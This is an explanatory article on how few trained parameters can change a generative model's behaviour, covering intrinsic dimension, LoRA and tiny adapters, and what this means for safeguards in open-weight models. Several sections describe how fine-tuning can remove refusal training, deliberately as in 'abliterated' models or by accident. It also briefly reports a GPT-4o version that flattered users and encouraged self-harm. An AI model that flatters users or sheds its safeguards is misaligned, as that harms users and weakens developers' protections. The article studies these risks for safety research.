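# How few parameters it takes to change a generative model's behaviour, and what that means for the safety of open-weight models

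## What are open weights, fine-tuning and adapters?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output; a large language or image model has billions of them. Open-weight models include the language models Llama from Meta, R1 from DeepSeek and gpt-oss from OpenAI, as well as many image generators. People often call these models "open source", although most of their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code. A closed model stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API).

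Those who download and adapt open-weight models include individual developers, private companies and hospitals (University of Waterloo, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*). Seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla count cited by Hall (2026) in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. On cybersecurity tasks, open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten, according to an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body (summarised by The Decoder in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*).

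Changing how a generative model behaves often takes very few parameters, in some experiments fewer than a hundred. Why can such a small change have such a large effect, and what can't it do? Can a safeguard stored in a model's weights last once anyone may download, adapt and share the model?

### Weights and how training sets them

A neural network, the kind of program behind all these models, turns a word or a patch of an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a series of layers. Most of a layer's computation is multiplication by a weight matrix, a rectangular grid of numbers. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the input, with the weights taken from one row of the matrix. Between multiplications, the network applies simple fixed functions, without which the whole stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication.

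One example is the larger gpt-oss model, which has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The vectors that pass between the layers are 2,880 numbers long. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One matrix stores a vector for every token, which takes 201,088 × 2,880, or about 579 million, parameters. A second matrix of the same size turns vectors back into tokens at the end. Together the two matrices hold about one per cent of the model's parameters. The model's file is 60.8 gibibytes, small enough to run on one high-end graphics chip.

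The weights start out as random numbers, and pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage of training, adjusts them. During pretraining, a language model predicts the next token at each position in trillions of tokens of text. The training program measures the error, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced it, and moves each weight a small step in that direction. It then repeats the process with the next batch of text. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of chip time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. That knowledge is hard to remove later.

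Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, using the same mechanism as the original training but a far smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from questions paired with good answers, and each update makes it slightly more likely to reproduce those answers, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. An example answer therefore gives the model detailed information about wording and style, while a score may indicate only whether an answer was right or wrong.

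Developers use both methods to turn a pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. They also use both methods for refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests but does not remove its knowledge.

### From weights to text and pictures

A language model's software splits a prompt into tokens and looks up the vector for each. The layers then transform these vectors. Some matrices control how much each token's vector draws on those of earlier tokens, and others work on each vector separately. After the final layer, the output matrix turns the last token's vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

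A model produces a refusal the same way it produces any other sentence. It declines if its weights make the opening words of an apology more likely than those of an answer. The network has no separate rule forbidding a subject, so a change to the weights that shifts those few probabilities can change whether the model refuses.

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, the network sees pictures mixed with a known amount of random noise and learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, runs the network, subtracts part of the estimated noise and repeats, typically for tens of steps. Another network turns the text prompt into vectors. Weight matrices inside the image network mix these vectors into the calculation at every step, so the same starting noise leads towards a bicycle under one prompt and a bowl of soup under another.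 Many systems compute the estimate twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference to make the picture match the prompt more closely.

### Adapters and rank

Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. A developer who wants ten variants of a 60-gibibyte model then has to store ten files of about that size, and training needs far more memory than running the model does. An adapter avoids most of this storage and memory use. It is a small set of trained numbers added to a model to change what it does, while the original weights stay frozen. The adapter is saved as a small file that users can attach, detach or share on model-sharing platforms.

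How small the file can be depends on rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix, or a change to it, can act. Take this matrix:

```
2  0  1
4  0  2
6  0  3
```

The matrix with rows (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 3) has nine entries, but every row is a multiple of the top one. For the input (1, 5, 1), the top row gives 2×1 + 0×5 + 1×1 = 3, and the other two rows give 6 and 9. The input (0, 0, 4) gives 4, 8 and 12. Every output is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so all outputs lie on one line and the matrix has rank 1. If the bottom right entry changes from 3 to 4, the same two inputs give (3, 6, 10) and (4, 8, 16). These are not multiples of each other, so the rank is now 2. A three-by-three matrix can have a rank of at most 3.

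A matrix of rank 1 takes little space to store. The column (1, 2, 3) and the row (2, 0, 1) are enough to rebuild all nine entries above, since each entry is a number from the column times a number from the row. Storing six numbers instead of nine saves little, but the saving grows with the size of the matrix. A square matrix with 2,880 rows has 8,294,400 entries, and a rank-1 change to it needs only 5,760 numbers, less than 0.1% as many. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common adapter, uses this by adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix.

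"Few parameters" means few numbers that training is free to choose, but changing them can still affect how the rest of the model works. A rank-1 change, for example, can alter all 8.3 million entries of the matrix at once, although the entries cannot change independently because just 5,760 numbers determine the whole pattern.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer can try to keep a model from doing harm in four ways: by controlling access to it, by running filters alongside it, by training it to refuse harmful requests, and by preventing it from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. Downloading the weights affects each of these safeguards differently.

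A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over who can use them. The provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a faulty version. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A hosting site can delete a model's page, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers deletion a significant barrier to casual misusers, but copies on other people's machines remain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight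 models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can recall the weights.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads the user's request or the main model's answer and blocks what it classes as harmful. OpenAI uses such filters in its own products, in addition to training the models to respond safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Users cannot remove a filter that runs on a provider's servers, but someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave it out. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute still considers filters released alongside open weights useful, because they prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated misuse and give other developers something to build into their products. OpenAI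 told developers using its open-weight gpt-oss models that in some settings they would have to add such protections themselves.

A model's learned refusals are part of its weights, so they come with the download and cannot be left out as a separate component. But the downloader can change the weights, and further training can make the model less likely to refuse, just as earlier training made it more likely to. Tamper resistance is how hard it is to undo a safeguard while keeping the model useful. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the work onerous. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute judged that a few minutes of fine-tuning could undo the methods then available for hardening a model. Refusal training also leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a model that stops refusing can use that knowledge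 without relearning it.

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. They do this through pretraining data filtering, which means leaving dangerous material out of the data from which a model first learns. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss with text on hazardous biology. If the knowledge is missing, there is nothing in the weights to uncover, so a downloader has to supply it, either by training the model on the missing material or by giving it documents when it is in use. Supplying documents requires no change to the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, ranks filtering among the most durable defences available but advises against relying on it alone, partly because downloaders can supply documents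 in this way. Results also vary with how developers carry out the filtering, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which the filter used for gpt-oss proved ineffective.

### Deliberate and accidental tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal states in a way that weakens its safeguards, on purpose or by accident. It does not include jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a refusal. A jailbreak does not change the weights, works for one conversation, and is a problem for closed models too.

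People commonly alter models deliberately so that they no longer refuse requests, and the practice is growing. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 of these "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Many of these uploads may be variants of the same few models, and the count does not show how many people use them or for what. But Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tse and colleagues observe that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, so that everyone else only has to download it.

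Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards even when the people doing it want to keep them. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records, which contain nothing harmful. The training rewards the model for being helpful in the company's style, but the records include no examples of declining a request. Tse and colleagues class this as an accident risk and deliberate removal of safeguards as misuse. They point to experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened a model's refusals. The company may well not notice, because the model has become better at its job and few customers make requests it ought to refuse.

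A defence can work against accidental loss of a model's refusals but fail against deliberate removal. Refusals that survive ordinary training are enough to prevent accidents, but stopping deliberate removal means withstanding someone who picks training data to break them, checks the result and tries again. Filters are also more useful against accidents, because a company that has weakened its model's refusals unintentionally has every reason to leave the filter running, while someone who removed them on purpose has no reason to keep it.

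## What does it mean that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension?

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of free parameters with which a model can learn the task to a set standard. For fine-tuning, this number can be tiny compared with the size of the model. In the best-known case, about 200 parameters were enough to fine-tune a language model with some 355 million weights. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) introduced the method for measuring intrinsic dimension in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* to find out how many parameters a network needs.

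### Training in a random subspace

All the weights of a network, D of them, make one long list of numbers, θ₀. Li and colleagues froze the list and trained a much shorter one, z, which has only d numbers. A fixed matrix P, with D rows and d columns of random numbers, turns z into a change to all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Each column of P is a random direction in the space of all possible weights, and the matching number in z sets how far the weights move in that direction. Since z starts at zero, training begins at θ₀. Training updates only z, so the weights can only reach points in a d-dimensional subspace, or slice, of the full space. Li and colleagues repeated the training with larger and larger values of d and noted the value at which good solutions first appeared.

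A model with four weights shows how this works. Suppose that it does its task perfectly whenever the first two weights add up to 6 and the last two also add up to 6. It starts at (1, 0, 2, 1), where the sums are 1 and 3, so they have to rise by 5 and by 3. Take one random direction, (1, 2, −1, 2). Moving z₁ steps along it raises the first sum by 3z₁ and the second by z₁. The first sum comes right at z₁ = 5/3 and the second at z₁ = 3, so no single value will do. Now add another random direction, (2, −1, 0, 1), which raises both sums by 1 per step. Training has two equations and two unknowns:

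```
3z₁ + z₂ = 5
 z₁ + z₂ = 3
```

The solution is z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2, which gives the weights (6, 0, 1, 5). Almost any other pair of directions would have worked, with different final weights. The intrinsic dimension is 2 because the task sets two conditions, and it would still be 2 if each sum included two thousand weights. Li and colleagues' toy problem has 1,000 weights in ten groups, with a required sum for each group, and random subspaces began to contain solutions at d = 10, as expected.

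Real tasks have no clean line between success and failure, so Li and colleagues counted a subspace as successful if a network trained within it reached 90% of the score it gets when training can adjust every weight. If full training gives 85% accuracy, the threshold is 76.5%. Requiring the full score gave erratic results, because matching a very well-tuned network could take nearly as many dimensions as the network has weights, and tiny differences in accuracy near the top greatly changed the measured dimension.

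### Measurements on small networks

Li and colleagues measured image classifiers and programs that learn to control a simulated body or play a game, all trained from random weights without pretraining.

| Task | Type of network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Reading handwritten digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
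| Reading handwritten digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Playing the video game Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Memorising random labels for digits | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Classifying large photographs (ImageNet) | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

The last two rows show that the intrinsic dimension is not always low. When Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of 50,000 digit images, there was no pattern to learn, so the network had to memorise every label, which took 3.8 trained numbers per label. On ImageNet they could reliably establish only a lower limit.

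Intrinsic dimension also depends on how well the network suits the task. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, which helps when neighbouring pixels are related. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, the convolutional network's intrinsic dimension rose from 290 to 1,400. The fully connected network's stayed at 750, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours.

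The size of the network had surprisingly little effect on its intrinsic dimension. Across 20 fully connected networks trained to recognise digits, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every extra weight was redundant, adding one more direction in which the network could move without losing its solution.

### From small networks to language models

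Two years later, three researchers at Facebook applied the method to fine-tuning in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020). They set θ₀ to the weights of a pretrained model instead of random ones. They wanted to know why developers could fine-tune a model with hundreds of millions of parameters on a few thousand examples without the model simply memorising them.

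The matrix P was difficult to store. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model that Facebook had pretrained to fill in missing words, a P with 1,000 columns would have taken up 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues instead used the Fastfood transform, which Li and colleagues had already used for their largest networks. It replaces the matrix with a series of fast operations that flip the signs of some of the input's entries at random, mix all the entries through a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions, shuffle them, multiply each by a random number, and mix them again. A program can regenerate all the randomness from a seed, the single number that starts a random-number generator, so it doesn't need to store a large matrix.

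They also tried a version that uses one of the d trained numbers per layer as a multiplier, so that training can make bigger changes in the layers that matter more for the task. For each model and dataset, they trained 100 times, with d from 10 to 10,000, and kept the smallest d that reached 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

One test was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 trained numbers with the layer multipliers and 322 without. With multipliers, the smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896, and BERT-Base, an older model from Google, needed 1,608. On a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, RoBERTa-Large needed 774. These figures are upper limits, because a better subspace than a random one might need fewer dimensions.

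The 207 figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the task has only two possible answers. A model that guesses already gets at least half of them right, so fine-tuning only has to make up the difference between that and 90% of the full score. RoBERTa also classifies sentences rather than writing them. The result shows that a few hundred numbers can direct what a pretrained model already represents towards one narrow decision, which is much easier than teaching it to write in a new way.

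Aghajanyan and colleagues then tested whether pretraining causes the low dimension. They pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch, saved a copy every 10,000 updates up to 200,000, and measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks on each copy. The dimension fell steadily as pretraining went on, although the pretraining didn't include any of the six tasks. Harder tasks, such as logic questions written to make such models fail, had a higher dimension throughout than easier ones, such as telling good reviews from bad.

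Larger models had lower intrinsic dimensions too. The evidence for this is weaker, because Aghajanyan and colleagues compared published models from several families, which differ in data and method as well as size. Training a series of models that differed only in size would have cost too much. The trend was still strong, and it appeared on other datasets besides the paraphrases. But among models with around 100 million parameters, the pretraining method mattered a great deal, and RoBERTa's did best.

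### The generalisation bound

A low intrinsic dimension also offers an answer to the question of memorising. Suppose that each of the d trained numbers can take r different values. Training can then produce at most r^d different models. If r^d is small, it is unlikely that one of those models fits all the training examples by luck and fails on new ones. If it is huge, a lucky fit is easy to find. With m training examples, Aghajanyan and colleagues arrive at this bound, which holds with high probability:

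error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + O(√(d/m))

The expression does not include D, the total number of weights. For the paraphrase task, √(207/3,700) is about 0.24. Replacing 207 with the full 355 million weights gives about 310, which is useless as a limit because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The 0.24 is not a guarantee, because the O hides a constant and the full formula has d × log r in place of d. For numbers stored in 32 bits, the log r factor alone raises 0.24 to about 1.1. The bound is best read as describing how the gap between training and test error should change with d and m. It also covers only models trained inside the random subspace, which ordinary fine-tuning can leave. Across their pretraining run, Aghajanyan and colleagues found that a lower dimension was correlated with higher accuracy on new examples and a smaller gap, but longer pretraining could have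 caused both the lower dimension and the better results.

### Why a random subspace can contain a solution

In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always meets a given infinite plane, because their dimensions add up to at least three (1 + 2 = 3). It almost always misses another line, because 1 + 1 is less than three. Likewise, in D dimensions, if the good solutions form a flat set with s dimensions, a random subspace with d dimensions almost always meets it when d + s ≥ D, so the smallest d that works is D − s. In the four-weight example, the solutions form a plane, so the smallest d is 4 − 2 = 2.

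On this reasoning, if 207 random directions are enough for RoBERTa-Large, its adequate solutions extend in all but about 200 of 355 million independent directions. A randomly chosen set of weights may still be unlikely to be a solution, just as a random point in a room has no chance of lying exactly on a given plane, even though the plane extends in two of the room's three directions.

Real solution sets are curved and limited in extent, so their size and distance matter as well. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, compare the search to looking at the night sky in a random direction and hoping to see the moon. The closer the observer is to the moon, the more of the sky it fills. Seen from the starting weights, the set of good solutions likewise fills some part of the view. Larsen and colleagues measure that part by its Gaussian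 width, w, which is roughly how far it extends along a random direction, averaged over many directions. The square of the width takes the place of s, and a theorem that the mathematician Yehoram Gordon proved in 1988 leads to the threshold:

d* = D − w²

A random subspace very probably misses the solutions if its dimension is below the threshold, and very probably hits them if it is above, provided that the set of solutions has no awkward gaps or hollows. In experiments on small image classifiers, Larsen and colleagues saw the success rate jump from almost zero to almost 100% as the subspace's dimension d passed a threshold. When they trained some networks normally for a few steps before confining them to a subspace, those networks needed fewer dimensions to reach high target accuracies.

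For a bowl-shaped error surface, their result gives a rough upper limit on d*. Each direction adds R²/(R² + r²) to the limit, where R is the distance from the start to the bottom of the bowl and r is how far the weights can move from the bottom in that direction before the error becomes too high. A steep direction, where r is small compared with R, adds nearly 1, while a shallow one adds nearly nothing. If ten of 1,000 directions are steep (r = 0.1) and the rest are shallow (r = 10), the limit is about 20 dimensions when R = 1 and about 5 when R = 0.1.

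*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction of the solution matters as well as its distance. Two tasks with the same bowl and the same R can need different numbers of dimensions if one solution lies along the steep directions and the other along the shallow ones. In controlled tests, the paper's formula closely matched the measured thresholds. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random plane meets the solution set with probability one. Under this strict definition, any solution set of limited extent has the full dimension D, because a random plane with fewer dimensions always has some chance of missing it. Measurements therefore need some tolerance, such as a 90% bar.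 The paper also works out the dimension closely for simple networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another network, but gives only an upper limit for deep networks. A lower limit would require a description of every set of weights that solves the problem, which mathematicians do not yet have.

### What pretraining contributes

The geometry explains why a subspace can be enough, but not why pretraining lowers the required dimension. The simplest explanation is that pretraining brings the weights close to solutions for many tasks at once. Larsen and colleagues' experiments support this for networks of up to about 270,000 weights, but the early training steps in those experiments used the same data as the later ones. A language model pretrains on general text, and its weights have to end up close to solutions for tasks it has never seen.

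Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this directly on large language models. They made many copies of a pretrained model, added small random noise to all the weights of each copy, and counted how often a copy did better on a task than the original. In the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of copies that improved rose with model size. Most of the improved copies gained on one task and lost on others. Gan and Isola then developed a training method that tries thousands of random changes, keeps the best 50 copies and chooses each answer by a vote among them. On mathematics, coding, writing and chemistry tasks, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning that used the same amount of computation.

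Guessing failed on networks without pretraining and on GPT-2, an early language model with about 0.1 billion parameters. It began to work well at around 1.5 billion parameters. A smaller experiment, with a network that predicts the next point on a curve, suggests that variety in pretraining matters. After the network was trained on many kinds of curve, small random changes to it produced many different plausible continuations. Without pretraining, such changes had almost no effect, and after training on straight lines alone, there was little left for them to improve.

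Part of the gain was superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 percentage points by putting its answers in the format the marking program expected, and 12.3 points by solving problems it had previously got wrong. Gan and Isola also required only that a model do better than the original, which is a lower standard than reaching 90% of full fine-tuning's performance. Still, the experiment measures how much of the neighbourhood consists of improvements, which intrinsic dimension can't measure.

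Random directions can be useful even when no single guess succeeds. Evolution strategies train a model by trying random changes and combining them according to their scores. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) reports cases in which every altered copy of a language model did worse than the original, yet the combined changes improved it. Each change did harm overall but still contained information about which direction was better.

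Another explanation is that only a few directions are steep, meaning that moving along them changes the score a lot. A random subspace then only needs to allow the right movement along those few. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that fine-tuning works like this, and point out that evolution strategies can train models with billions of parameters using about 30 random changes per step. Cheng and colleagues cite several studies that measured the curvature of deep networks and found a few steep directions among many flat ones. But these findings concern deep networks in general, so steepness alone can't explain the difference that pretraining makes, and the explanation works best together with nearness.

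A more mathematical account treats fine-tuning as almost linear. If the weights move only a little, the model's output changes nearly in proportion to each weight's movement, and fine-tuning becomes a form of regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data. The features come from the pretrained model and stay fixed. In such a model with one output, each training example adds one equation, so fitting 3,700 examples takes at most about 3,700 dimensions. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove that the approximation is close if training includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. They also note earlier results in which ordinary fine-tuning, without the penalty, did not always behave linearly. The account is well supported when fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained weights and doubtful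 otherwise, and it does not explain why the dimension is 207, so far below the limit of 3,700.

Pretraining may also supply the directions. Any weight matrix can be split into pairs of directions, called singular vectors, each pair with a strength. An input along the first direction in a pair produces an output along the second, scaled by the pair's strength. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, found that the strongest directions barely change during fine-tuning. Putting the pretrained directions back into a fine-tuned BERT model barely affected its performance, while random directions ruined it. Swapping the 30 strongest directions between models fine-tuned for different tasks also did little harm. More pretraining data made the directions more stable.

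Yu and colleagues then froze the directions and trained only how strongly the leading ones act and combine. This performed nearly as well as other parameter-efficient methods while training 0.2% of the parameters. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses what pretraining built, but 0.2% of such a model is still far more than 200 numbers. Their analysis also gives a more mundane reason for much of the directions' stability: fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little for strong directions to turn much.

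Proofs about how training behaves mostly concern simplified models, and many of them are about rank, which is different from intrinsic dimension. A step along a random direction in weight space is controlled by a single number but usually makes a full-rank change to each matrix. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) presents a proof that training stays within a small subspace throughout, but for networks without non-linear functions between layers and for data that is itself low-rank. Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, solve a one-layer model exactly, including how the quality of pretraining affects a later rank-1 change. However, they assume that the new task differs from the old one by a rank-1 change, which is what needs explaining. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks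 Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) proves, without the linear approximation, that low-rank best solutions exist when training includes a particular penalty. None of these results derives a figure like 207 from the way a real language model learned from text.

### Parameters and bits

Intrinsic dimension depends on the model, the task, the threshold and the method of measurement, and changing any of these can change it enormously. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on one set of school mathematics problems and varied only how the example answers were written. To reach the same standard, the model needed 3.9 million trained parameters when the answers gave short explanations, 1.5 million when they gave a short program for a computer to run, and 5.2 billion when they gave only the final result.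 Adding two irrelevant steps to each short explanation raised the requirement from 3.9 million to 533 million.

These figures cannot be compared with RoBERTa's 207, because Prasad and colleagues used LoRA adapters of different sizes instead of random subspaces. This is also why the count could exceed the size of the model, since at full rank an adapter's two matrices can hold twice as many numbers as the matrix they change. The researchers argue that only the order of the results matters, and the styles of answer with the lowest dimensions generally produced the most accurate models. A figure for paraphrases is therefore weak evidence about another change in behaviour, such as the loss of refusals.

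The measure also counts numbers regardless of how much information each one holds. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. At 32 bits each, RoBERTa's 207 numbers take 6,624 bits, or 828 bytes, and at 16 bits each they take half as much. In principle, a single number with enough decimal places could hold all of that information. Li and colleagues point out that parameter counts are a fair stand-in for bits only when every number has the same precision.

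Even then, the count can greatly overstate the information being stored. A random label for one of ten digits holds about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them hold about 166,000 bits. Li and colleagues' network needed 190,000 numbers to memorise those labels, and at 32 bits each, that many numbers can hold some six million bits.

Those 828 bytes are useless without the seed, which is needed to rebuild P, and the pretrained model, which takes up about 1.4 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight. In the proof of their bound, Aghajanyan and colleagues call the seed and the pretrained weights a "helper string" and don't count its length towards the size of the change. They describe pretraining as building a compression scheme for language tasks, so the more the model already contains, the less a new task has to add. The pretrained model acts like a codebook that lets a short code stand for a long message, and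 anyone can download an open-weight model.

The random matrix adds no information about the task unless someone chooses it with the task in mind. Larsen and colleagues also tried directions chosen using the task. They trained small networks in full, extracted the main directions in which the weights had moved, and started again, training only along those directions. Between 20 and 60 trained numbers were then enough for full accuracy, far fewer than with random directions. But that count leaves out much of what the full training had learned, which was already in the directions.

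Gan and Isola's guessing method is the extreme case, because it trains no parameters. It makes each altered model by adding noise from a seed to the original, and learns only which seeds to keep. Recording a choice of one seed out of 5,000 takes about 12 bits, and recording a choice of 50 takes about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. Keeping 50 out of 5,000 raised the accuracy of a model that answers questions about photographs from 56.6% to 69.0%, though some of that gain may come from having the 50 altered models vote on the answers. The number of trained parameters is zero, even though the noise changed every weight in the language part of each copy.

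## How few numbers can retrain a language model?

In a language model with seven billion parameters, LoRA trains a few million numbers, and adapters derived from it have cut that to hundreds, to 13 and even to one. Whether such a small adapter is useful depends on the model, the task and the kind of feedback used in training.

### LoRA

Suppose that W is a frozen weight matrix with d rows and k columns. LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds the product of two thin matrices to it. One of them, A, has d rows and r columns, and the other, B, has r rows and k columns:

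W' = W + AB

The layer now computes Wx + A(Bx) for an input vector x. B condenses x into r numbers, and A turns those numbers into a correction to the layer's output. At rank 1, B measures one feature of the input, and A adds one fixed pattern to the output in proportion to that feature's strength. Each extra rank adds another feature and pattern.

At the start of training, one matrix holds random numbers and the other holds zeros. Their product is zero, so the model behaves exactly as it did before. If both held zeros, training could not start, because changing either matrix alone would leave the product at zero. After training, a developer can keep A and B as a separate file or add their product to W, which gives an ordinary model of the original size.

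The matrix A holds d × r numbers and B holds r × k, so LoRA trains r(d + k) numbers per matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, that is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16,777,216 in the matrix itself. At rank 1, the lowest possible, it is 8,192. But a model has many matrices, and a rank-1 adapter for all those in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about three million parameters, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines.

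### LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA

To get below that, a developer can fix the thin matrices in advance and train something smaller between them. LoRA-XS takes them from the very matrix it is changing. It keeps the r strongest pairs of singular vectors, each of which links an input direction to an output direction. It puts their output directions in a matrix U, their strengths in Σ and their input directions in V, and freezes all three. Training adjusts only R, a grid of r by r numbers:

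W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

With r = 2, the two strongest pairs might have strengths 5 and 2. If an input contains 1 unit of the first input direction and 3 units of the second, the original matrix produces 5 × 1 = 5 units along the first output direction and 2 × 3 = 6 along the second. If R has 0.1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, the adapter adds 5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 to the first output, as though the first pair had become 10% stronger. If R's only nonzero entry is instead 0.2 in the top right corner, the adapter adds 5 × 0.2 × 3 = 3 to the first output, because the second input direction now affects an output that used to depend only on the first input direction.

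LoRA-XS trains r² numbers per matrix, however large the matrix is. That means 64 at rank 8 and a single number at rank 1. Even one per matrix adds up in a large model, to 560 in a Llama model with 80 layers and seven matrices in each. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA to go lower still. It builds R from u fixed grids of random numbers, P₁ to P_u, and trains only how much of each to use:

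R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u

Several matrices can share the same short vector v. If all of them share it, the whole adapter has just u trained numbers, and with u = 1, training adjusts a single number that changes every matrix at once. The method closely resembles the random subspaces used to measure intrinsic dimension, except that its random directions are limited to changes that the strongest singular vectors allow.

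Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 196 matrices to adapt. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, trained all three kinds of adapter on it.

| Method | What training adjusts in each matrix | Fewest trained numbers for Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every entry | 7.6 billion |
| LoRA | Two thin matrices, r(d + k) numbers | About 2.5 million |
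| LoRA-XS | A grid of r² numbers | 196 |
| TinyLoRA | u amounts, which matrices can share | 1 |

An adapter file needs to hold only the trained numbers, because anyone with the model can recompute U, Σ and V from its weights and regenerate the random grids from a seed. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes.

### The 13-parameter experiment

Morris and colleagues, from Meta and two American universities, studied how small an adapter can be and still improve a model's mathematics. They trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average.

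In one series of experiments, they trained on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school word problems. They went through it three times, with four answers per problem. In another, they trained on 8,523 harder problems with eight answers each, and tested the results on six sets of problems. They tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each update moves the numbers, and for each size of adapter they kept the one that did best on average over three runs. The second series gave these scores for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

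| Test | No training | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | 100,352 numbers | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| Minerva | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| Olympiad | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 40.4 |
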